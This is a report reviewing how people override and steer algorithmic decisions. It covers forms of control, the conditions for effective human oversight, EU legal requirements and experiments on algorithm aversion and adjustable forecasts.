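# How people understand and use controls for overriding and steering algorithmic decisions

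## What counts as being able to override or steer an algorithm

Banks, courts, hospitals, employers and online platforms use algorithms to score people, rank options, recommend actions and sometimes make the decision itself. Many of these systems let a person change the result. For example, a judge may depart from a risk score, a driver may take back the wheel, and a viewer may press "not interested" under a video. Designers and lawmakers provide these controls hoping that people will catch errors, handle unusual cases sensibly and keep some say over decisions that matter to them. Psychologists, engineers, economists and lawyers have all studied whether this happens, often using different terms, so a few need defining first.

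A person overrides an algorithm by replacing, reversing or setting aside one of its outputs. For example, someone who finds a plumber's invoice in the spam folder and moves it to the inbox has overridden the email filter. A person steers an algorithm by changing its inputs, settings, goals or training data so that its later outputs differ, as when the recipient adds the plumber's address to a list of safe senders so that future invoices reach the inbox. Some mail programs do both with a single "not spam" button, which moves the message and gives the filter an example to learn from. People who press it may think they have only moved a message.

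The plumber has neither option, because they cannot open the customer's spam folder. They can only ring the customer or complain to the email provider, which is an appeal, a request that somebody else change the result. The recipient is the operator, the person who works with the system and may be able to change its output. The plumber is the affected person, the one the algorithm decides about. Each has an intervention path, meaning the steps from noticing a problem to having the result changed, including getting any permission needed. The recipient's path takes a couple of clicks, but the plumber must first find out that a filter caught the invoice, and most plumbers would assume that the customer is slow to pay.

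### The forms of control

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, uses the example of a warehouse system that decides when to reorder goods. A buyer who works with such a system might have any of these controls:

| Form | What the buyer does | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | Cancels the proposed order | Override |
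| Free edit | Replaces the quantity with any other | Override |
| Bounded adjustment | Changes the quantity by at most a fixed amount, say 10 percent | Override within a limit |
| Escalation | Passes the order to a manager who can change it | Override by someone else |
| Changed inputs | Corrects the stock count, after which the system calculates again | Steering |
| Saved preference | Sets a standing rule, such as never to use a certain supplier | Steering |
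| Stop | Switches automatic ordering off | Sets aside all outputs until the restart |

A veto lets the buyer refuse 500 boxes of screws but not order 300 instead. A free edit lets the buyer order any number, including a badly wrong one. A bounded adjustment limits the harm from a careless edit but also keeps the buyer from fixing a large error. If the right number is 300, the buyer can go no lower than 450. Changing the algorithm's inputs is partly override and partly steering, because the correction affects the present order as well as later ones. The algorithm still makes the decision, though, and its new number may be no better than the old one.

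An edit can also either improve the wording of a decision or replace the decision itself. For example, a worker reviewing a stiff letter that grants a refund might soften the letter or refuse the refund. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a specification for software in which people review the work of AI agents, includes a field to record which kind of edit the reviewer made. If a log records both kinds only as "edited", nobody can tell afterwards whether frequent edits point to a problem with the wording or with the judgement.

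Controls also differ in how long their effect lasts, which is central to Herrmann's idea of intervenability. Herrmann defines an intervention as an action that temporarily changes how an automated process behaves. A system is intervenable if its interface brings together what people need to act and to observe the effect. Herrmann's example is an office coffee machine with a knob for the amount of water. Turning the knob is an intervention if it affects only one cup, but if it changes every later cup, the user has reconfigured the machine and the next colleague gets weak coffee without knowing why.

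Stopping a system is a cruder form of control. Some truck drivers switch off their brake assistant near motorway entrances, where cars cutting in trigger needless braking, and occasionally forget to switch it on again. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a preset time, with a signal when it resumes. Restarting a stopped system can also be slow and expensive, so people may let a process run even when they doubt it.

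Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels by how much planning they require. At level 1, a person pauses the process or rejects a result, such as by holding back an order until a storm has passed. At level 2, the person takes over by hand or modifies the result. At level 3, the person changes data, thresholds or rules for the current case. Level 4 covers the same changes made as experiments, as when a plant operator raises an alarm threshold to see whether the pump really fails. Level 5 changes take effect in the future, and level 6 changes affect several connected processes, so the person must also watch for side effects. Levels 1 and 2 are mostly overrides, and the others are temporary steering. The ranking comes from a psychological theory of how people plan actions, not from measurements of effort, and exceptions are easy to find. For example, taking over a car at a construction site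 is level 2 but surely harder than turning down the garden sprinklers for a few days, which is level 5.

Within an organisation, different people usually hold different controls. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves each decision, from a human on the loop, who monitors and steps in for exceptions, and a human over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews results in aggregate. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient provides real-time oversight, a developer who retrains a drifting model provides systemic oversight, and a hospital officer who orders the retraining provides compliance oversight. The radiologist can override the report but may have no way to steer the system.

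### When a control is real

A button on a screen proves little. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, started from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be the reduction of risk, and worked out what a person needs in order to achieve it. They arrived at four conditions:

- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or to its effects.
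- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including the risks, the available actions and their likely results.
- Self-control: the person can decide on any course of action open to them and carry it through. Someone exhausted, or bored into inattention, cannot.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to do what the role calls for.

A danger goes unchecked if no available action would avert it, or if the person does not know of the danger or the action, cannot take that action, or does not want to. Sterz and colleagues treat all four conditions as matters of degree, and say that how much is enough depends on the context. A factory robot may need a stop button, while a tool that ranks university applicants may need only an admissions officer who can disregard the ranking.

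The group requires the same three conditions, causal power, epistemic access and self-control, for moral responsibility. So an operator who cannot change the outcome is not morally responsible for it, whatever their job description. People seem to feel this too. In an experiment on drone oversight in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash.

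Gaube and colleagues turn the conditions into questions an auditor could ask an organisation. Do the overseers have the right information, and can they detect the cues that matter and interpret them correctly? Do they have the permission, skill and willingness to act, and is the intervention feasible given its effort, cost and risk? For the interface, Herrmann recommends controls that are quick to reach, show when an intervention begins and ends, and let people undo it. Together, this work gives five tests for a control. The person must know it exists, be able to find it, have the authority and time to use it, and be able to judge when to use it, and the result must then change and stay changed.

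Epistemic access includes both knowing that a control exists and being able to find it. An operator who does not know that a score can be corrected will not look for the button, and one who does know may still fail to find it in a menu. It is hard to tell from outside whether the people affected by a decision lack this access. Few complaints may mean few errors, but *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that they may also mean people do not know the procedure or fear the consequences of using it.

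A person may have formal authority to override an algorithm but be discouraged or prevented from using it. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a Polish example in its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025). Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories with different levels of support. Advisers could formally override the category, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

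The time reviewers have is easier to measure. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), domain experts had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on two exercises with 41 student answers each, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants still often checked them one by one, and found this ineffective and frustrating. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) sensibly recommends that if a competent reviewer needs more time than is available, the action should be kept out of the review queue and the machine should act within limits that people set beforehand.

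Judging when to intervene is probably the hardest test to meet, because the algorithm's output influences the person's judgment. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other information shows it is wrong. Sterz and colleagues note that this is especially likely with reliable systems. When a machine rarely fails, people reasonably turn their attention elsewhere, and a long run without bad consequences can then lead to what psychologists call learned carelessness. In an experiment described in the European Union paper, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy dropped significantly when the suggestion was wrong, even among experienced radiologists.

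Explanations do not reliably solve this problem. The same paper cites an experiment in which Jacobs and colleagues (2021) gave 220 clinicians descriptions of patients and machine recommendations for antidepressants. Wrong recommendations with a limited but easily understood explanation made the clinicians' choices less accurate. Having reviewers form a judgement before they see the machine's is more promising. According to Sterz and colleagues, making people think about a case for a while first seems to counter part of the effect, though it also makes them like the system less.

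People also err by relying too little on algorithms. Algorithm aversion is reluctance to use an algorithm that performs at least as well as the human alternative, and it may lead an operator to override correct outputs.

Even a well-judged action has no effect if the system or the organisation ignores it. Sterz and colleagues call such controls pseudo-options. Their examples are a stop button that does not work and a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. A related term is placebo control, a setting that has no effect on the output but can raise perceived control, which is how much influence people believe they have. Other systems openly offer no such option. Assessors in Australia's aged care system, for example, cannot override the algorithm.

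The requirement that a result stay changed is compatible with Herrmann's view that interventions should be temporary. Herrmann wants the system to return to normal operation, but the effect on the case in hand may last. If a benefits officer approves a claim against the algorithm's advice and a nightly update restores the refusal, the officer did not have a working override.

None of the five tests covers fitting intentions, which belong to the person rather than the control, but management still shapes them. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, a system compared tax data with the incomes that welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff could in theory stop a notice, but performance targets rewarded the number of notices issued, and many employees processed them without proper review. Sterz and colleagues point out that even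 a duty to give reasons can discourage correction, because overseers who must file a report after each override may let a bad output stand when they have no good explanation ready.

### What European law requires

Two EU laws deal directly with human control over automated decisions, and a third, the Digital Services Act, covers online platforms. The first, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), or *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), focuses on the people affected by decisions. Its Article 22, as adopted, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the exception is contract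 or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must also lay down suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not require it to include these three.

In this report's terms, this is a right of appeal. The article does not describe what the human who intervenes must know or be able to do. Its scope also depends on the word "solely". The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* explains automated processing as processing without human intervention, so an organisation might conclude that a clerk who clicks "confirm" takes its decisions outside the rule. The European Data Protection Supervisor considers this a mistake and says the process is in effect automated if the clerk accepts the output mainly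 because a machine produced it. The supervisor offers this as a practical point and states that it is not interpreting the law.

The AI Act starts from the operator. Its Article 14, which appears in the version of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems while these are in use. The provider must deliver the system in such a way that the people in charge of oversight can, "as appropriate and proportionate":

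- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or "disregard, override or reverse" an output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Of the four conditions, the list covers epistemic access and causal power well. It doesn't cover how much time a reviewer gets per case or how overriding often affects a reviewer's career. An organisation could buy a system that satisfies every item on the list and still run it the way the Polish job centres ran theirs.

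These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the original date as 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force days before then and postponed the rules. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the change to the lateness of both the technical standards and the national authorities. High-risk systems on the market before the new dates generally fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate rule for systems intended for public authorities.

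The data protection supervisor's paper of 2025 is in large part a warning to anyone who writes or applies rules like these. It lists twelve assumptions about automated decisions that people wrongly take for granted:

- About the technology: the system will meet only the conditions its designers planned for, and it will hand over to a human when a case is unusual.
- About people and machines together: automation leaves human judgement untouched; a decision is not automated if a human supervises it; operators have the authority to decide; a human and a machine together do better; operators have suitable means to override; explanations improve oversight; oversight can make up for a poor system.
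- About people: operators know what to do, are able to do it, and have fitting intentions.

The supervisor supports the list with cases. In 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades. About 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Such cases show that an assumption can fail, but not how often it does, and Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators did find automated systems' errors. It is therefore safer to check each of the twelve assumptions in the particular workplace. Skipping the check can also harm operators, who may be blamed when an automated system fails. Madeleine Elish, whom the European Union paper quotes, coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person in that position.

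### How researchers study controls

Much of the evidence comes from laboratory choice experiments, in which researchers give participants a task with known answers, randomly assign them different controls, and record who relies on the algorithm, who changes its outputs and how accurate the final answers are. Random assignment isolates the effect of the control, but the experiments are weak on realism. Herrmann observes that interventions respond to exceptional problems that nobody can anticipate or reproduce systematically. Experimenters have to plant enough errors for participants to encounter several within an hour, and people who see an error every few minutes are probably more alert than a night-shift operator who sees one a year.

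Simulators add time pressure and physical controls. They let researchers measure how quickly a person responds and whether the response would have prevented an accident, without putting anyone at risk. In a field experiment, an organisation changes a control for some of its staff, sites or customers but not others. The stakes and habits are real, but often no one knows the correct answer in each case, and the organisation decides what the researchers may vary.

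An audit examines the system more than the person using it. Researchers use a control on a test account, then compare the algorithm's output with its output for a matching account where they didn't use the control. This is the most direct way to detect a placebo control, because users who believe a setting works will report that it does. Auditors can also check an organisation's records to see who overrode which decisions.

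Interviews and workshops can reveal people's reasons. After the marking exercise, participants in the study by Faas and colleagues asked for a clear account of their responsibilities, insight into how the AI reached its marks, a meaningful part in the process, and exchange with other overseers and with the AI. With only four groups, the study is useful for design ideas but not for estimating how common these wishes are. Experts can also judge a design against written principles. In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) had 13 practitioners each rate two technologies against draft principles, on a scale from "clearly violated" to "clearly applied". One of the fourteen final principles is that machines should defer to people.

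People can feel confident overseeing an algorithm and still miss its errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people who oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of generating evidence that would have exposed a fault. Studies should therefore measure trust and perceived control separately from the override rate (the share of an algorithm's outputs that people change or reject) and override quality (whether the changed decisions turn out better than the algorithm's would have). They should also measure the effort people spend on oversight, which can differ between systems with similar accuracy. The same paper reports on two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach 76 percent reliability, one needed human review of 39.2 percent of its work and the other 29.6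 percent.

Results also depend on the comparison. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which combinations of human and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. This is a demanding standard, and where the human was the better of the two, the comparison was with the human alone, so the result does not show that people always make a good algorithm worse. Gaube and colleagues describe increasingly ambitious aims, from taking over when the system fails, to catching its errors, to performing better together than either does alone. A stop button may work well for taking over from a failing system without helping the human and AI perform better together.

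### Why the override rate says little

The override rate is the easiest of these measures to collect because it can be calculated from an ordinary log. But a high rate doesn't prove that reviewers are vigilant, nor does a low one prove that the algorithm is good. For example, imagine an algorithm that makes 100 yes-or-no decisions and gets 20 wrong. Two reviewers, Ruth and Karl, each go through all 100 and override 20.

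| | Ruth | Karl |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 20 | 20 |
| Overrides that hit an error | 15 | 4 |
| Algorithm's errors left standing | 5 | 16 |
| Correct decisions turned into errors | 5 | 16 |
| Errors in the end | 10 | 32 |

Ruth and Karl both override 20 percent of the outputs, but Ruth halves the number of errors and Karl raises it by more than half. Karl's overrides do no better than chance. One output in five is wrong, so reversing 20 at random would, on average, correct four errors and introduce 16 new ones.

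If a reviewer makes k overrides and a share p of them correct errors, the overrides remove kp errors and add k(1 − p) new ones. The total number of errors therefore changes by k(1 − p) − kp = k(1 − 2p). For Ruth, p is 0.75 and the change is 20 × (−0.5), or 10 fewer errors. For Karl, p is 0.2 and the change is 20 × 0.6, or 12 more. Overrides reduce errors only if more than half of them correct one, and below half, overriding more at the same rate adds more errors. Overriding a lot also lowers p, because the number of errors to correct is limited. A reviewer who overrides 40 of the 100 decisions and catches all 20 errors has a p of 0.5 and ends with 20 errors, the same number the algorithm made on its own.

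The rule works only if reversing a wrong answer gives the right one, which is true of yes-or-no decisions but not of grades, prices or diagnoses. If only a share q of the overridden errors end up right, the change in the number of errors becomes k(1 − p − pq). When q is one half, two in three overrides must be of wrong answers to break even. The rule also gives all errors equal weight. If a missed brain haemorrhage does nine times the harm of a false alarm, a radiologist who overrides the machine's "no bleeding" reduces total harm when more than one in ten of those overrides is right, even if the number of errors goes up.

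This complicates the indicators that people propose for checking human review. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* holds that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing. An override rate of zero is a reasonable warning sign, but it might come from neglect or from a fair estimate of one's own ability, since an operator who cannot pick out errors with better than even odds does the least damage by leaving the outputs alone. The same work recommends comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. Ruth and Karl would both pass this check, since both rates are 20 percent.

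Telling them apart requires knowing which outputs were wrong, which is often impossible in real use. A bank, for example, never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. One way round this, also recommended in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, is to plant known faults among the cases and count how many the reviewer catches. At their current rates, Ruth would catch about 75 percent and Karl about 20 percent. The catch rate isn't enough on its own, because a reviewer who reversed every output would catch all the planted faults but also reverse the 80 correct decisions among the original 100. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* adds that correction rates should be combined with a qualitative review of individual cases, which is slower but might show why Karl picked the 20 he did.

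## Experiments with forecasts that people may adjust

Forecasts suit laboratory experiments on overrides because researchers who already know the outcome can check each change against it. Most of these experiments start from the problem that people often reject a forecasting model that outperforms them. The researchers wanted to know whether people would accept the model if they could change its forecasts, and how the changes would affect accuracy.

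### Algorithm aversion

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) called this reluctance algorithm aversion. In five studies, people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake, and often chose the human even after watching the algorithm do better. Yet most participants who knew nothing about the algorithm's performance chose to use it. People seem to have objected more to seeing an algorithm make mistakes than to using one at all. Any forecast of exam results or sales will sometimes be wrong, so people who react this way will end up rejecting almost every algorithm.

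Participants in the same research tended to think that algorithms weigh information more consistently and avoid obvious mistakes, but humans are better at learning from mistakes and spotting exceptions. Someone with these beliefs might be content to leave ordinary cases to the algorithm but want to step in when a case looks unusual.

Researchers disagree about how common algorithm aversion is. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found in several experiments that people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. The effect weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports algorithm aversion rates in an aircraft identification task of 45.1 percent for the general public and 44.4 percent for a sample from the US Military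 Academy at West Point. That study uses a looser definition of aversion, counting any rejection of correct advice, even though a person who rejects one correct answer may still be right to trust their own judgment in general.

### The test-score experiment

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people would be more willing to use an algorithm's forecasts if they could edit them. The published paper has three studies. Their open draft, under the same main title, has four because it includes a second study that the published paper mentions only as a replication in the supplement. The draft's Studies 3 and 4 are therefore the published Studies 2 and 3.

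Study 1 is the same in both. In a university laboratory, 288 people predicted how 20 real American high school students had done in a standardised maths test. Each answer was a percentile, so a student at 70 had done better than about 70 percent of the others. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as their favourite subject and how many of their friends were not going to college. They could also use a statistical model that analysts had built with data from thousands of students. The researchers told them at the start that the model used only those nine facts and that its estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

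Participants received $10 for an hour of experiments, including 20 minutes for this one, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. The bonus was $5 for an average error of at most 5 percentiles and fell by $1 for each further 5 percentiles of error. An average error of 17.5 percentiles earned $2, and an average error above 25 earned nothing.

The researchers assigned each person at random to one of four conditions:

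- No change: participants used either the model's forecasts for all 20 students or their own for all 20.
- Limited change: participants who chose the model could move each of its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles.
- Limited number of changes: participants who chose the model could replace 10 of its 20 forecasts with any number they liked.
- Free use: participants saw the model's forecast for each student and then entered any number they liked.

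In the first three conditions, people chose once, before seeing the first student, whether to use the model. Those who turned it down never saw its forecasts. Free users did not get this choice, so they have no choice rate.

### How little control was enough

The table shows the share of participants who chose the model.

| Study | People and task | No change | Limited size of change | Limited number of changes |
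|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, both versions | 288 in a laboratory, maths percentiles | 32% | 76% (up to 10 percentiles) | 73% (10 of 20 forecasts) |
| Study 2, draft only | 1,040 online, ranks of US states by airline passengers | 47% | 75% (up to 5 ranks) | 77% (10 of 20 forecasts) |
| Study 2 as published, Study 3 in the draft | 816 online, maths percentiles | 47% | 71%, 71% and 68% (up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles) | not tested |

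In Study 1, the share of people who chose the model more than doubled when they were allowed to make limited changes to its forecasts. People who were allowed to make changes also made smaller errors and earned more. Those who couldn't make changes did worse because fewer of them used the model, not because they were worse at forecasting.

The most surprising result is in the last row. A cap of 2 percentiles attracted about as many people as a cap five times as large, even though it gave them very little influence on the result. Participants who moved every forecast in the right direction would cut an average error of 17.5 only to about 15.5. That is close to a placebo control, which social media users often suspect they have. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome, but not necessarily more. They also accept that they may have missed a small effect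 of the cap's size, and that a cap of 1 or 20 percentiles might have given a different result.

The preference for adjustable forecasts may not have much to do with algorithms. In a supplementary experiment with about 2,000 people, the researchers offered some participants a statistical model's forecasts and others an earlier participant's forecasts. All participants read that these forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Permission to adjust by up to 5 percentiles raised uptake of the model's forecasts from 46 to 69 percent and uptake of the other person's from 21 to 41 percent. So people wanted to adjust a person's forecasts about as much as a model's, and without that permission they were much less willing to rely on the person. This looks more like faith in one's own judgement than dislike of algorithms, and it fits the finding by Logg and colleagues that people favour algorithms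 less when the alternative is their own estimate.

### Limits on the size and number of changes

People who could edit the model's forecasts used less freedom than they had. In Study 1, people who could change forecasts by up to 10 percentiles moved them 4.71 percentiles from the model's on average. Dietvorst and colleagues report in the draft that this average rises only to 5.16 when unchanged forecasts are excluded, so those forecasts explain little of the result. People who could replace 10 forecasts replaced 8.54 on average, and only 39 percent replaced all ten. When the researchers compared caps of 10, 5 and 2 percentiles, the average changes were 5.00, 2.61 and 1.33. People with a cap of 5 used only about half of it, even though people with a cap of 10 made changes of about 5. Perhaps people take the cap as a hint about how large a change is reasonable.

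By contrast, people who could change only 10 of the 20 forecasts made large changes to the ones they picked. The draft reports an average change of 10.58 percentiles across the 10 forecasts that each person could alter. The published paper reports 5.29 for the same people because it averages over all 20 forecasts, including the 10 they could not change.

The two kinds of limit led to similar accuracy in Study 1, but not in the airline study, which only the draft describes in full. The airline model was off by 4.3 ranks out of 50. People who could change each forecast by up to 5 ranks moved the model's forecasts by 1.83 ranks on average, while people who could replace 10 forecasts moved those by 4.17. The second group chose the model just as often, but its final forecasts were no better than those of people who could change nothing, partly because the people in this group who turned the model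 down happened to be poor forecasters. The researchers still concluded that it may be better to limit the size of changes than their number, and used only size limits in the studies that followed.

The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on uptake. In the airline study, the difference in average error between the two kinds of limit just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, although the difference in bonuses was clear. The result also depends on participants having no information that the model lacked. The draft cites research by Fildes and colleagues (2009) on supply chain companies, where experts' large adjustments to an algorithm's forecasts reduced error but small ones did not. An expert who hears that a big customer is closing its factory needs to make one large change, which a tight cap on the size of changes would block. A limit on the number of changes,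 which a vending machine company has tried with its workers, would allow it.

### After people have seen the model fail

In the earlier studies, people chose before they had any experience with the model. Algorithm aversion is strongest after people have seen errors, so the final study (Study 3 in the published paper, Study 4 in the draft) had two rounds of 10 forecasts. In the first round, half of the 818 online participants had to accept the model's forecasts, a quarter could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could use them as much or as little as they liked. Participants then learned their average error and chose a method for the second round.

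People who could edit the model's forecasts were more satisfied with the method than people who could not, and those who could change them by at most 10 percentiles were about as satisfied as those who could edit freely. According to the draft, only the group without any control became significantly less satisfied after learning the results, even though its forecasts were at least as accurate as the others'. In the second round, 30 percent of those who had been able to edit chose to use the model with no changes, compared with 12 percent of those who had not. These differences may not mean that control builds trust in the algorithm, because the people without control had made no forecasts of their own and so had not found out how hard the task was. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that this may have led people in that group to overrate themselves.

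The average errors in the second round were:

| Method people chose | Average error in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model with changes of up to 10 percentiles | 17.90 |
| Model without changes | 18.20 |
| Model with free changes | 20.25 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.50 |

People's changes to the model's forecasts had no detectable benefit or harm when the changes were capped, but unrestricted changes erased about a third of the model's advantage over people working alone.

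### How editing can help and hurt

When people can adjust an algorithm's forecasts, some use it who would otherwise have ignored it. This improves accuracy if the algorithm forecasts better than they do. But people can also change any of the forecasts, and bad changes reduce accuracy.

Suppose that a share u of people use the model, that the model's average error is M, that people's own average error is H, and that edits add an amount d to the model's error. The average error of the whole group is then u(M + d) + (1 − u)H. If permission to edit raises the share of users from u₀ to u₁, the group's error falls only when

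(u₁ − u₀)(H − M) > u₁d.

The left side is the gain from extra uptake, and the right side is the error that the edits add. The studies by Dietvorst and colleagues give rough values for both. Permission to edit raised the share of people who chose the model from 47 percent to about 71 percent. If M is 18.2 and H is 24.5, the gain disappears once the edits add about 2.1 percentiles of error. Free editing added 2.05, which nearly cancels the gain, while capped editing added none.

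| Arrangement | Share using the model | Average error of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Optional, no changes | 47% | 21.5 |
| Optional, free changes | 71% (assumed) | 21.5 |
| Optional, capped changes | 71% | 19.8 |
| Compulsory, no changes | 100% | 18.2 |

This is only an illustration, because the uptake figures and the errors come from different studies, and in the second round people had chosen their own method. Still, it shows that capped editing improves accuracy when half the staff would otherwise ignore the model, but not when everyone would follow it.

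In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) gave the same maths test task to 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich. Participants chose between forecasts from the model and forecasts from another person, rather than their own. The researchers had selected these forecasts so that the two never differed by more than 2 percentiles. Choosing the model more often therefore could not improve accuracy, which left mainly the effect of participants' edits. Some participants had to hand the decision over completely, while the others could change the forecast as much as they liked.

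Participants chose the algorithm 66 percent of the time even when they could not edit its forecasts, which is evidence against a general aversion to algorithms. Permission to edit raised this share by 7 percentage points and made participants more confident in the forecasts they submitted. Those forecasts were slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 without editing.

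The loss is small, but people's choices about where to intervene are worrying. Sele and Chugunova classed the worst quarter of the forecasts, those off by at least 26 percentiles, as large errors. Participants changed 60 percent of these and 64 percent of the others. When they changed a forecast, they moved those with large errors by 9.6 percentiles on average and the others by 11.3. People who are meant to step in when the algorithm is badly wrong should change its worst forecasts more often and by more. Participants changed 63 percent of all forecasts, so they were not just clicking through.

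A likely explanation is that participants could not pick out the bad forecasts because they saw the same facts as the model. If a student who looked weak on paper had done very well, the model's low forecast would have seemed sensible to a person too. In the terms used for human oversight, participants had causal power but lacked epistemic access. The researchers also gave no feedback between forecasts, so participants could not learn from bad changes. They withheld it because in real use it can take a long time to find out whether a prediction was right.

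### Showing people how the model works

If people edit an algorithm's forecasts because they do not understand it, an explanation might make editing unnecessary. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* by repeating the Dietvorst design with a new task and adding a model whose workings people could see. They asked 280 people online to predict how many bikes a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour. Participants saw six facts, including temperature, wind speed and time of day, and were told that demand ranged from 0 to 1,000 bikes, averaging 190, and that the model was off by 80 bikes on average. They could earn a bonus of up to £5.

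The researchers varied two things independently. One was the freedom to edit. People could change nothing, change each forecast by up to 50 bikes, or use the forecasts freely. The other was whether people saw how the model worked. The model was of a kind that lends itself to this, a generalised additive model, which starts from a base number and adds a separate contribution for each fact:

prediction = base + f₁(temperature) + f₂(wind speed) + … + f₆(time of day).

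Each contribution can be drawn as its own graph, which shows how many bikes a warm afternoon adds to the forecast or a storm subtracts from it. Half the conditions included these graphs.

Letting people edit the forecasts had much the same effect as in the earlier studies. Among those who could not change the model's forecasts, 51.1 percent chose the model, compared with 73.9 percent of those who could adjust them by up to 50 bikes. The graphs made no significant difference to this choice, as 63.9 percent chose the model with them and 60.2 percent without them.

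These results don't rule out an effect of transparency. Free users made no choice, so the uptake figures come from only 180 people, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of the graphs runs from about 11 percentage points lower uptake to 18 points higher. The graphs may also have improved the forecasts a little. The average error was 108.8 bikes with them and 115.9 without, and it was lower with the graphs in all three editing conditions, but chance could explain the difference. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants for a 95 percent chance of detecting an effect of this size. They did not measure whether people studied the graphs, which showed how the model worked in general, not how it arrived at each forecast. A better explanation might have a larger effect. The safest conclusion is that a small amount of control raised uptake more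 than these particular graphs did.

Participants did not need to understand the model to do well, because anyone who accepted its forecasts without adjusting them would have done better than the average participant in every condition.

| Freedom to change the forecasts | Average error in bikes |
|---|---|
| None | 128.3 |
| Up to 50 bikes | 109.5 |
| Unlimited | 100.0 |
| Model's stated error | 80 |

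In the bike study, free users did slightly better than people with a cap, though not significantly. In the study by Dietvorst and colleagues, free editing was worse than capped editing. The difference probably comes from who saw the forecasts. The capped group in the bike study includes the 26 percent who turned the model down and then worked without it, whereas every free user saw a forecast before entering a number. Seeing the forecasts also helped in Study 1 of the Dietvorst paper, where free users ended up 8.18 percentiles from the model on average, compared with 18.66 for people in the no-change condition, who made their forecasts without seeing the model's. No free user had an average error above 28 percentiles.

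Psychologists use the term anchoring for this pull towards a number that someone has just seen. A closely related effect made radiologists less accurate when an AI system gave them a wrong suggestion. Anchoring was useful in the forecasting experiments because the model forecast better than most participants. An employer who wants staff to benefit from a good forecast may therefore do better to show it to them than to ask whether they want to use it.

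Bohlen and colleagues found that 68 of 280 participants beat the model, and 67 of those 68 had access to its predictions. They suggest that these people found and corrected the model's weaknesses. Some may have, but luck is another explanation, because a person who makes small random changes to 20 good forecasts will sometimes improve on them. To tell skill from luck, researchers would have to give the same people another 20 forecasts and see whether they beat the model again.

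Some methods also raise uptake without letting people edit the algorithm's output. *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined the results of experiments on reducing algorithm aversion. Changes to the setting in which people encounter the algorithm worked best, with an average effect of 0.55 standard deviations. The paper's examples of promising approaches include telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms. If such messages work outside the laboratory, an organisation could get the extra uptake without the harm from bad edits, though it would be persuading people without giving them any more say.

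### Control over how the model is built

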